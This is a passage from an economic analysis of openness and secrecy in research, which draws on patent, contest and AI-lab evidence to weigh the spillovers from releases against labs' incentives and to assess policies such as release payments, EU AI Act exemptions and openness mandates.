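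Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32%, and large, older companies by only about 6%. Watzinger and colleagues suggest that small companies gained most because they had found it harder to negotiate licences. But follow-on work did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the case was about. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could now use Bell's inventions but still had hardly anyone to sell to.

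Bell did less work building on the opened patents, though its decline was smaller than the increase elsewhere. This doesn't show how an ordinary company would respond, because regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investments, which probably limited its losses from opening the patents. The settlement also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, so it had less reason to develop its other inventions, whether or not others could use them for free.

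### Secrecy imposed by law

The American government ran roughly the opposite experiment during the Second World War. The patent office ordered more than 11,000 applications kept secret, covering inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber, and lifted almost all the orders in November 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay hidden for years longer than one from 1945.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference, comparing secret patents with others from the same field and year and measuring how the gap varied with the length of secrecy. Among firms without government research contracts, brief secrecy in 1945 made a patent about 13 percentage points more likely ever to receive a citation than long secrecy from 1940. The extra citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years later. After that the difference faded, which suggests that long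 secrecy deprived the inventions of a generation of follow-on work but did not suppress them permanently. Gross found no such effect for firms with government contracts, which could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

He also found that firms shifted their patenting away from fields where they had received secrecy orders, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. In the late 1940s, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been ordered secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a firm with almost none ordered secret. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, so their research effort may have fallen less than their patenting.

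The orders withheld patent rights as well as information, and could keep firms from selling what they had invented. A lab that chooses secrecy can still sell its inventions, so this result need not contradict the argument that secrecy protects the incentive to do research. The wartime firms are more like a lab that cannot recover its costs because of a compulsory-openness rule, since in both cases research stops being profitable.

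Gross couldn't establish the effect on total invention, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. He did find that the orders kept information hidden, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents didn't become more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Secrecy lasted partly because anyone who broke it risked two years in prison, so the orders are a poor guide to how long an AI lab could keep a method from its competitors.

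A patent office can also disclose inventions earlier without taking away the inventors' rights. Since late 2000 the US office has published most applications 18 months after filing. Before that, it kept them secret until it granted the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied the effects of this change in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2019). Gross groups their work with two other studies of patent disclosure, which between them found increases in local patenting, citations and licensing. He notes that some legal scholars are sceptical, because much of what patents contain is available elsewhere and lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible. The inventors in these studies could also still get a patent. A lab that publishes a secret training method without patenting it has no such protection, so it might put less effort into research even if those inventors did not.

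### A contest with different disclosure rules

In a natural experiment, the opened and closed inventions may differ in ways nobody has measured. Random assignment avoids this problem. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and randomly divided them into three groups of almost equal size and skill. Everyone had two weeks to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School by writing a program that annotates genetic sequences quickly and accurately. A computer scored each submission, so people could test an idea, see the result and try again.

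In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In another, every submission immediately became visible to the whole group, with its score and its author's name. The third group kept its code private for the first week and shared everything in the second week. Even the first group could see everyone's scores.

| | Shared at the end | Shared from week two | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
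| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing code throughout reduced effort in every way that Boudreau and Lakhani measured. Fewer people took part, and they made an average of 3.0 submissions each, compared with 6.9 when code was shared only at the end. (The paper prints 3.9, but 99 submissions from 33 people is 3.0.) The 60% of participants who answered a survey reported working an average of 10.0 hours when code was shared throughout and 14.1 hours when it was shared at the end. If they were typical, the two groups worked about 330 and 650 hours in total.

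Yet the open group, which worked half as long, produced a much better program. Of its 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, opening an average of 34 submissions each. Individual scores in the private group rose and fell largely independently, while most of those in the open group rose together, close to the best score so far. The benefit of sharing outweighed the lower effort, at least for the best result, whereas in the two-firm model described earlier the two cancelled out. The median score was slightly lower in the open group.

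The open group also tried 30% fewer approaches, but it made 69% fewer submissions, so it tried more approaches per submission. The drop in approaches is therefore weak evidence that people copied one another instead of exploring. Stronger evidence is that the group's submissions were more concentrated on a few approaches, all from the more promising half of those in the experiment. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort probably explains part of the loss of variety.

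Following the crowd worked well because the crowd had found a good approach. On a problem where early success is misleading, the same behaviour could trap everyone in a poor approach, as in Zollman's simulations. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting sharing during the work to produce better results in general. They think the finding that should apply elsewhere is the trade-off between effort and reuse.

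Two things make even that trade-off hard to measure precisely. First, each group had $1,000 a week in prize money, but when code was shared throughout, only half went to the best programs. The rest went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Someone who hoped to win was competing for half as much, which may have discouraged people as much as the prospect of being copied did. Second, some people may have looked at the shared code and decided they couldn't improve on it, which would save wasted work.

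The other is that each rule had only one group. One excellent submission in the first few days could raise the scores of everyone who read it, so the 733 people were not 733 separate tests of sharing. With different people, the best score might have been much closer to 71. The group that shared from the second week offers some reassurance, since its participation, number of submissions and best score were all between those of the other two groups.

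That group's results also bear on whether labs should publish after a delay. A week of privacy kept 43 of the 46 participants and 25 of the 27 approaches, and after sharing in the second week, the group's best score was 12 points higher than the private group's. The group also had the highest median score of the three. One trial can't establish that a delay is the best compromise, but it is a reason to test delayed disclosure as an alternative to full openness or full secrecy.

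### Separating learning from lost business

None of these experiments directly measures both parts of the private-social gap, the unpaid gains to others and the loss of lead. The method that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen developed for research spending comes closest. It uses the overlaps in technology and sales described earlier to calculate two totals for each firm:

technology pool = the sum of (technology overlap × research) over all other firms

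market pool = the sum of (sales overlap × research) over all other firms

What makes it possible to separate learning from lost business is that some firms are close in one way and distant in the other.

In an invented example, firm X uses much the same technology as firm A but sells to different customers. Its technology overlap with A is 0.8 and its sales overlap is 0.1. Firm Y competes for A's customers using a different technology, so its overlaps are 0.1 and 0.9. When X spends another $100 million on research, A's market value rises by $7 million. When Y does the same, A's value falls by $8 million. If A gains g from each dollar added to its technology pool and loses h from each dollar added to its market pool, then

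80g − 10h = 7

10g − 90h = −8

The solution is g = 0.1 and h = 0.1, so A gains ten cents from a dollar of research it can fully learn from and loses ten cents when a direct competitor spends a dollar on research. Here, g corresponds to the unpaid gains to others and h to the loss of lead.

Two firms in the same field may also spend more on research at the same time because the field has become more promising, which would make it look as if one firm's research had helped the other. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others.

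The method would work poorly for frontier AI labs, because they use similar technology and compete for similar customers. If X and Y each had overlaps of 0.9 on both measures, the two equations would have the same left-hand side. An analyst could then estimate the net effect, g − h, but not g or h separately. Analysts could get around this by studying organisations that use a lab's methods without competing with it, such as drug companies. The Bell case allows a similar comparison, because Bell competed with firms inside telecommunications but was only a source of technology for firms outside it.

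### Where the findings agree

Opening existing results usually led to more work by others. The estimates above range from 17% for Bell's patents to as much as 40% for mice. Watzinger and colleagues also cite work that found gains of about 10% to 20% in biotechnology and chemistry, and 50% for patents that courts struck down. The 50% figure is probably too high for an average invention, because people go to court over the valuable ones. They also cite a study that found patents on human genes had no effect on later research. Since Williams found a large effect for Celera's genes, the form of the restriction seems to matter even within one field.

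The evidence on effort is more mixed. Effort fell in the programming contest and among firms under secrecy orders, and Bell did less with the patents it had to share. In all three cases, those doing the research could expect to earn less from it. Academics kept creating new mice, probably because they lost little from openness. An analyst should therefore ask how much of a lab's income depends on keeping a particular result to itself before assuming that its effort will fall.

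The two effects can be compared only in the same units, because a 17% increase in follow-on work is not a 17% increase in total progress. Suppose a lab would make 30 points of progress a year itself, and others would make 20 by building on its research. If openness raises the others' progress by 17%, it adds 3.4 points. The lab's own progress would have to fall by more than 11% to cancel that gain. If others would make only 5 points, a 3% fall would be enough.

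### Applying the estimates to AI

More than two thirds of the increase after Bell's release came from young and small companies and individual inventors. They could use a transistor patent without a budget like Bell's. A start-up that reads about a new method for training frontier models may be unable to try it at full scale, because one training run would cost more than the company is worth. Most of the gain from such methods might go to the few competitors with enough computing power. The Bell figures are a better guide to the effects of releasing results that are cheap to use, such as a testing tool or a small model.

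Publishing a secret method could also bring a larger gain than Bell's release did. Bell's patents were already public, so the settlement gave companies permission to use inventions they could already read about. When an AI lab publishes a method it had kept secret, others gain the knowledge as well. The gain is smaller if the method would soon have leaked anyway.

Copying is faster in AI than in most of these cases. Watzinger and colleagues measured the response to Bell's release over five years, whereas an outsider can download a model's weights in hours and start adapting it the same day. The benefits of a release may therefore come sooner, but the lab has less time to earn back its costs before others catch up. AI methods also go out of date. A gene sequence is still accurate after a year's delay, but if a training method is useful for only two years, keeping it secret for one wastes half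 its useful life.

The programming contest is closest to AI in how quickly work can be copied, since participants could open one another's code with a click. Its private group also resembled labs that publish benchmark scores but not their methods. But its participants were deciding whether to compete for about ten hours for a few hundred dollars. They had no investors to repay and no product to sell, so the fall in their effort is weak evidence of how much a lab would cut from a training budget of hundreds of millions of dollars.

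## Measuring the effects and the labs' choices in AI

AI has had no equivalent of the Bell settlement. Labs decide what to release and when, and their big releases have coincided with a general rush into the field. The evidence on what others gain from a release is therefore weaker than for genes or telephone patents. We have more evidence about what labs choose, since anyone can see whether a model's weights are available.

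### Research activity after the release of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, an advanced language model. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) asked whether this led the researchers to do more research or only to swap an older open model for a better one. Papers and patents appear too slowly to show the effect of a single event, so Habibi counted weekly contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers store and edit code. Contributions can be code changes, reviews of other people's changes or reports of problems.

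The study compared about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for language-model papers, excluding Meta's staff, with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. Activity among the language-model researchers dropped in the week of the release, probably because they were trying out the new model, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Relative to each person's earlier average, their activity rose by 120 percentage points more than the comparison group's. The difference was 135 points for academics and 89 for people in industry. Across different methods and periods, the estimates range from 40% to 140%.

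Even 40% would match the highest estimate for engineered mice, but these percentages give every person equal weight, so they can overstate the growth in total contributions. Suppose one researcher goes from 1 contribution a week to 3, and another goes from 50 to 55. Their average increase is 105%, yet together they contribute only 14% more. In raw counts, Habibi's estimate is about 0.8 extra contributions per researcher a week.

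Habibi doubts that the data can support strong claims about causation. Language-model researchers were already becoming more active before LLaMA's release, and nobody recorded which of them used it. OpenAI also released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. Still, allowing for a steady earlier trend hardly changes the result, and the increase remains, though smaller, if the data stop before GPT-4. But ChatGPT had appeared only three months before LLaMA, and people who maintain software outside AI had much less reason to respond to it. A comparison with them therefore can't separate LLaMA's effect from an accelerating interest in language models.

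Unlike earlier estimates, the study counts everything a person does on GitHub, so switching projects doesn't register as an increase. It provides less evidence on whether others could use the extra work. Changes to public code rose clearly among academics but not among people in industry, whose additional activity may have gone into private projects. GitHub data also measure how much people do rather than what they find.

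### Which models scientists use

Scientists in many fields rely on models that others have trained. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) searched more than half a million papers for signs of the use of foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. A biologist may find it hard, for example, to retrain a model on microscope images through a company's API.

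Few of these models were near the frontier. In 2024 nearly three quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, while most models that developers built were larger. The average model in a physics paper was six years old, and even in chemistry and linguistics, which keep up best, the average was more than three years. If that pattern continues, most sciences will take years to benefit from a frontier model that a lab opens today, although they may benefit for a long time.

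Trišović and colleagues suspect that small models hold science back. Papers that used a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after allowing for field and year. But well-funded groups can afford larger models and might have attracted more citations anyway. Between 2020 and 2023, scientists' use of closed models started low but grew much faster than their use of open ones, which suggests that many are willing to give up control over a model to get a more capable one.

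More recent data cover only language models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model for research, excluding those that used one only to help write the paper. Many of these papers compare several models, so they routinely include open ones. Papers that use a single model family better show what researchers prefer. Among these, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Open-weight families also reached 44%, half of which was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share using Meta's Llama fell from 12% to 8.6% in the last year.

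These shares show that researchers now routinely use open models, but measuring the effect on science also requires knowing what they would have done without them. Suppose 100 papers use Qwen, and the researchers would have written 80 of them anyway with Llama or a paid model. The release then made 20 papers possible and perhaps made the other 80 cheaper or better. Llama's share fell as Qwen's rose, which suggests that such substitution is common. The first good open model may therefore have added far more to science than the fifth.

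### Derivative models and the community gain

Labs often cite the number of derivative models, which developers make by fine-tuning someone else's weights. Jamison and Yu collected such figures for 95 open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. In the median month, 8 developers built on a given model, but the highest monthly count for any model was 534.

A derivative model shows that somebody found the original's weights worth adapting, but not that the new model is better than existing ones or that anyone uses it. Its maker might also have adapted a different model if the original had stayed closed. Comparing the number of derivatives of open and closed models is especially misleading, because when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the result usually stays on the lab's computers and isn't included in public counts.

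Jamison and Yu asked whether a model's owner gains when other developers build on it. They matched 62 models with their successors and compared each successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the number of developers who had built on the earlier version. An additional 100 developers was associated with a quality score about 0.05 higher. The average model had 24 developers and a quality score of 0.25, so the gain associated with those developers would be about 0.012, or 5% of the model's quality. For the most popular model, which had 178 developers, the gain would be about 0.09.

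This is the closest thing to a measurement of the community gain for AI labs, but the evidence is weak. The 62 pairs come from only a handful of companies, and the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Jamison and Yu control for the earlier model's quality, the new model's size and lasting differences between companies. They can't rule out that a company attracted more developers while also spending more on training data, which would have improved its next model anyway.

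The results also suggest that being more open attracts developers to a model of low or average quality, but that this effect shrinks as quality rises, disappearing at a quality score of about 0.43 and turning negative above it. One possible reason is that the best open models are too large for most developers to run themselves. All the models in the sample had downloadable weights, so "more open" here means a freer licence or better documentation. The estimates don't measure what a closed lab would gain by publishing its weights for the first time.

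### The same proofs from two labs

Openness could also speed up progress by keeping labs from duplicating each other's work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately reached some of the same mathematical results. In October, each published a method for solving 3-SAT, the logic puzzle described earlier, in less than exponential time, which most experts had thought impossible. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, dates its central idea to ten days before OpenAI's release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both labs released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on 23 November.

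If one lab had shared its progress earlier, the other could have worked on a different problem. But these cases are weak evidence of how much work labs duplicate overall. Famous problems attract many labs, so labs probably overlap less in the rest of their work. On the other hand, a lab beaten to a result may never mention its own attempt, so some duplication goes unreported. A second proof can also be useful if it introduces a different technique.

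Publishing a proof reveals less to rival labs than publishing the AI methods behind it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians can build on the proofs at once, while a rival lab learns that an AI system can find them but not how to train one. Publishing the proofs helps outsiders a lot and reduces the lab's lead only slightly, so even a lab in a close race has good reason to do it.

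### How much companies publish

Companies' AI methods are harder to track because secret methods leave no public record. One approach is to count papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

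Companies may have funded more papers even though their share fell. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found that five leading conferences, four of them also in the earlier study, published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, or about 26% growth a year. At that rate, a share that fell from 11% to 9% over two years would still mean about 30% more industry-funded papers. Acknowledgements may also miss research by a company's own employees, who have less reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. The funding data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT was starting the commercial race.

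Published papers have become much more open. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check more than 50,000 of them and found that the share providing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But this share excludes research that never reaches a conference, so it can rise when companies publish less. If 60 of 100 papers share their code and companies then stop submitting 20 of the 40 that don't, the share rises from 60% to 75%, even though the number of papers sharing code hasn't changed.

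John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his team searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author was at the company. More than half the companies had no qualifying papers, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report whose title means "More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper". The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received nearly 40%, though only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

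The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues in the same report that where a company publishes matters less than whether it provides enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it. That is the right standard for judging spillovers, but a count of papers doesn't show whether a company meets it. The study also excludes Google and Meta, which are listed companies. Many of the 317 companies probably apply AI without doing much research on it, so they may have had little to publish.

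A change in one lab's rules is better evidence of growing secrecy than any of these counts. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important generative AI papers by six months. In 2017 a Google team had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rivals built their businesses on it. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist whom 许 quotes, points out that Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid for it. Other labs may well have learned from Google's experience.

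### Do leaders close and followers open?

The game described earlier predicts that trailing labs will usually open first. Habibi tested a similar idea on 86 models with scores on MMLU, an exam-style test marked out of 100, by calculating each model's lead over the best open model available at the time. Each additional 10 points of lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, a model's absolute score made almost no difference.

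This finding fits the prediction, but Habibi's measure of a lab's position differs from the game's. Suppose a lab's model scores 80, the best closed rival scores 90 and the best open model scores 65. By Habibi's measure, the lab is 15 points ahead of the best open model, so it is less likely to open. In the game, the lab is 10 points behind its best rival and probably has little to teach that rival, so it is more likely to open. Habibi's measure is better suited to a theory about sales, in which customers pay only for what a model offers beyond the best free one. The finding supports both theories when the lab leads everyone, and it can't be used to choose between them.

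A few organisations also built most of the top closed models. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic prefer secrecy for some other reason and have the most computing power, their models would be better and closed without one causing the other. A stronger test would follow the same lab as its position changes. Three decisions by OpenAI fit the prediction. It released the weights of GPT-2, an early model, but kept GPT-3 closed when it was far better than the open alternatives. In August 2025 it released open weights again with GPT-OSS, while continuing to sell access to its leading models.

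Meta's choices are harder to explain by its competitive position. It published Llama's weights, then kept its Muse Spark model closed, then released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. A change in position could explain one of these reversals, but it could explain both only if Meta had caught up and then fallen behind again in a short time. Google keeps its larger, stronger models closed and its smaller ones open, which any of the theories would predict.

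The most capable open models now come from labs that trail the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

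These figures compare models that the public can use. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have far more powerful models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the real frontier. Even so, if an equally good open model will appear in three months anyway, publishing the weights of today's best public model mainly gives outsiders access three months earlier. Publishing the training methods could be worth more, since a model with similar scores may not reveal them.

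### Other reasons to open or close

Some labs release their models openly because they make money from other products. In Habibi's data, models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than those of other companies with a similar lead. Habibi explains this by how many products a company has that could use the model. A company with few products needs the income from selling access. One that owned nearly all the possible products would gain little from outsiders' improvements, because its own would far outweigh them. A company in between has enough products to benefit from openness and still needs outside help. Even Microsoft's patents on language generation appeared in only 12% of the technical categories in which anyone was using the technology, so large companies seem to be in this middle group.

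Of the alternatives to position, this one has the best evidence, although that evidence covers only three companies. Jamison and Yu's results add some support. Of the four open developers they examined separately, only Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, showed a clear short-term return from openness. For the group as a whole, they attribute most of the benefit to better models later. But they estimate the costs and benefits by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. If a company opened its models to please its government or attract staff, their method could wrongly count the effect of that motive as a long-term return.

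Attracting recruits is probably a weaker reason for labs to publish than it used to be. OpenAI grew to thousands of employees while very few of them published regularly, so a leading lab can evidently attract people without publishing much. High pay and access to computing power may make up for the lack of publication. A smaller lab that can't match those salaries may depend more on its reputation for openness. None of these studies measures how many researchers a lab loses through secrecy.

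The effect of national policy on openness is difficult to separate from that of competitive position, because the leading Chinese labs are both Chinese and behind. In Dunivin's data, after adjustment for field and date, 37% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open models the figures were 15% and 18.5%. Chinese scientists therefore seem to favour Chinese models, which happen to be open, rather than open models in general. This indicates who benefits from the releases but not why DeepSeek or Moonshot made them. Amazon's release of Ergo suggests that trailing labs outside China choose openness too. The clearest test would be whether a Chinese lab that took the lead kept publishing its best model. Policy would be the better explanation if it did, and position would be if it closed the model.

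Safety gives the leading lab another reason to close, since the most capable model is often the most dangerous. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that many employees no longer think their strongest models can be released safely. Some want to restrict such models to internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Some employees fear that executives will put profits first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

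Delaying customers' access to a model is better evidence of a safety motive than keeping its weights secret. A lab that worries only about rivals will want to sell access to its best model while keeping the weights secret. A lab that worries about what the model could do may withhold it from customers as well, and lose the revenue. A delay isn't conclusive evidence, because a lab can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which helps it compete.

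### Distillation as a spillover without consent

Rivals can learn from a lab's model through its answers, even if the lab keeps the weights secret. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar responses. The developer doesn't get the original weights or training methods, but it gets examples of good behaviour that would cost far more to create from scratch. It pays the usual price for access, which may be much less than the examples are worth to it.

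In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

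How much open developers depend on distillation affects how to interpret the three-month lag. If they depend on it heavily, their models stay close to the frontier partly because closed labs sell access. A leader that stopped selling access would then also slow open developers down, so an analyst couldn't assume that an equally good open model would soon appear anyway.

Distillation also changes the leader's options. Suppose that in the earlier example, a full release would still bring the leader 4 points and the follower 8, but the follower can now gain 5 points by distilling a model that the leader sells through an API.

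| Leader's choice | Leader gains | Follower gains | Change in leader's lead | Change in total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell access through an API | 0 | 5 | −5 | +5 |
| Release everything | 4 | 8 | −4 | +12 |

Of the last two options, releasing everything is better for the leader, because secrecy no longer protects much and openness at least brings outside help. But a leader that cares only about its lead would choose the first option and withdraw the model. Customers would lose access and the follower would learn nothing. Income from the API, which the table leaves out, prevents this. A leader that can raise enough money without customers, or that values its model mainly for its own research, has less reason to keep selling access.

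## Choosing a policy that brings the labs' choices closer to the social best

In the three-lab example, the leader stays closed because opening would shrink its lead by 4 points, although its release would add 27 points to total progress. A policy can compensate the leader for that loss or force it to open. It can also reduce what rivals gain from the release, or fund research by people who have no lead to protect.

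### Paying labs to release

Suppose a point of lead is worth $100 million to the leader. The leader would then open its research for any payment above $400 million. The payment is worthwhile if society values a point of total progress at more than about $15 million ($400 million divided by 27).

A government wouldn't know which labs would open only if paid. If it offered $400 million to every lab that opened, the follower and the laggard would collect it too, although they would open anyway. The bill would rise to $1.2 billion for the same 27 points, so each point would have to be worth about $44 million for the policy to break even. The policy is failing in this way if most of the money goes to labs that were already open and the leaders publish no more than before. A lab might also collect the payment for results its rivals already know. Paying only for releases that outsiders later use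 would prevent that, but use can take years to measure.

A government could instead raise the community gain by paying outside developers to improve what the leader releases. If that raised the leader's community gain from 4 to just over 8, the leader would open without being paid, and its release would add 31 points instead of 27. But this works only if the improvements suit the leader's own systems. If the follower gains as much from them as the leader does, the leader still loses 4 points by opening.

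### Lighter regulation for open models

An exemption from regulation works like a payment equal to what the lab saves by not having to comply. The EU AI Act exempts providers of some general-purpose models from some obligations. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model qualifies if it has a free and open-source licence, its provider doesn't monetise it, and its architecture, parameters and usage information are public.

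The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category the Act reserves for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of such models, open or not, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security. In the three-lab example, the leader would almost certainly fall into this category, so opening would save it little. The follower and the laggard might qualify for the exemption, but they open even without it.

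The ban on monetisation may exclude other useful releases, because a company that charges for the model itself loses the exemption. The exemption therefore most helps universities, non-profit groups and small developers, for whom paperwork can be an obstacle. Leaving out the most capable models is sensible for safety, but it means the exemption can't be expected to change what the leading labs do.

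The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to measure the exemption's effect, but a useful test would be whether developers just below the systemic-risk category begin to release more than similar developers outside the EU market.

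### Where to set the definition of open

An exemption needs a definition of openness, and governments disagree about it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the EU's rules with Singapore's framework, under which an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch. Many companies call a model open-source if its weights are downloadable and its licence is fairly permissive.

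In their model, a developer offers a general-purpose AI model to a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1. If openness falls below the regulator's threshold, the developer pays a penalty, which represents the obligations that open models avoid. Openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, but the developer can charge only for the part it keeps closed. Revenue equals the performance of the adapted model.

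In one of the paper's cases, the original model has a performance of 0.1. Without regulation, the developer stays almost fully closed and the specialist barely improves the model. The developer earns 0.047 and the specialist earns 0.049. Suppose the openness threshold is one half and the developer's contract gives it 80% of the revenue from the closed part. By the paper's equations, if the developer opens halfway, the specialist raises performance to 0.249. The developer then earns 0.061 and the specialist earns 0.104, both more than without regulation. Under this contract, the developer would earn 0.079 by staying closed, so it opens only if the penalty is above 0.018.

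(The paper's formula for the break-even penalty gives 0.136 here, which is too high. It credits the closed model with improvements that the specialist would make only to the open one.)

The same rule fails if the original model has a performance of 5. With the same contract, the developer earns 3.95 by staying closed and loses 0.21 by opening halfway, partly because releasing a better-performing model costs more. It would pay any penalty up to 3.95 rather than open, so a penalty that gets the developer of a weak model to open would only tax this developer. A penalty above 3.95 would lead it to withdraw the model from the market.

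Between these cases, a stricter threshold can help specialists but hurt the developer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust penalties to a model's performance. They consider only one developer and one specialist and leave out safety risks, so their analysis can't show whether the strongest models should be open. But it suggests two signs of a badly chosen definition. If the leading developers pay the penalty and change nothing, the threshold is too strict for that penalty. If many releases barely meet the definition, developers are probably withholding whatever the definition doesn't require.

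### Requiring every lab to open

A mandate avoids having to find the right payment. But a developer that is required to open can change its prices as well as cut its research.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Fasheng Xu and colleagues, examines this response in a version revised in November 2026. As described earlier, a business customer's experience of adapting an established developer's model gives it a reason to stay, while that developer's openness helps a newcomer attract it in the second period. When both developers charge the same fee in that period, the customer stays if

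kQ₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is how much the customer adapts and uses the model in the first period, k is how strongly that experience reduces later costs, and η₁ is how open the established developer was.

When k is small, keeping the customer isn't worth the effort, so the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When k is intermediate, the developer still charges the high fee but restricts openness so that the newcomer benefits less. When k is large, it charges a low fee and opens further, because the extra use builds up experience that keeps the customer.

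A rule requiring full openness makes the customer leave in every case, so the developer has no reason to charge the low fee and charges the high one. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, in which the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5 and full openness is 1.5. Welfare is the profits of both developers and the customer, plus the benefit to the people who use the product.

| Strength of learning (k) | Fee without the rule | Openness without the rule | Welfare without the rule | Welfare with the rule |
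|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 59.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

In the bottom row, the higher fee discourages the customer from adapting the model, which lowers welfare by 13.0 in the first period. The newcomer's model is easier to adapt in the second period, which raises welfare by 8.4. The paper calls the overall loss an openness trap.

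At these values, the trap occurs in the model only when k is above about 0.257, and the paper considers k only up to 0.267. The loss in that range is at most 9%, whereas at k = 0.22 the rule more than doubles welfare. The trap is a reason for a regulator to watch prices, but not a general argument against mandates.

The trap can also disappear if some of the customer's experience is useful with the newcomer's model. The established developer then finds it harder to keep the customer, so it has less reason to offer the low fee. At the values in the table, the loss vanishes once the learning that carries over has a strength of about 0.005, compared with 0.26 for learning about the established developer's own model. The loss can also vanish if published material does little to help the newcomer. If the newcomer has to pay to enter the market, a mandate can raise welfare by making entry worthwhile,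 although the trap remains possible when entry is cheap.

If the trap occurred, fees would rise soon after the rule took effect, and customers would then spend less on adapting models. A rise in fees alone wouldn't be enough to identify the trap, because in the paper's model fees can also rise when welfare improves. The paper holds the quality of the original models fixed, so any fall in research effort would be an additional loss.

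No current law goes as far as this imagined rule. The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require particular documents, and some of the documents the EU requires go only to regulators or to firms that build on the model. A confidential report to a regulator may improve safety, but it gives other labs nothing to build on, so it should not count as openness.

### Subsidising the use of models

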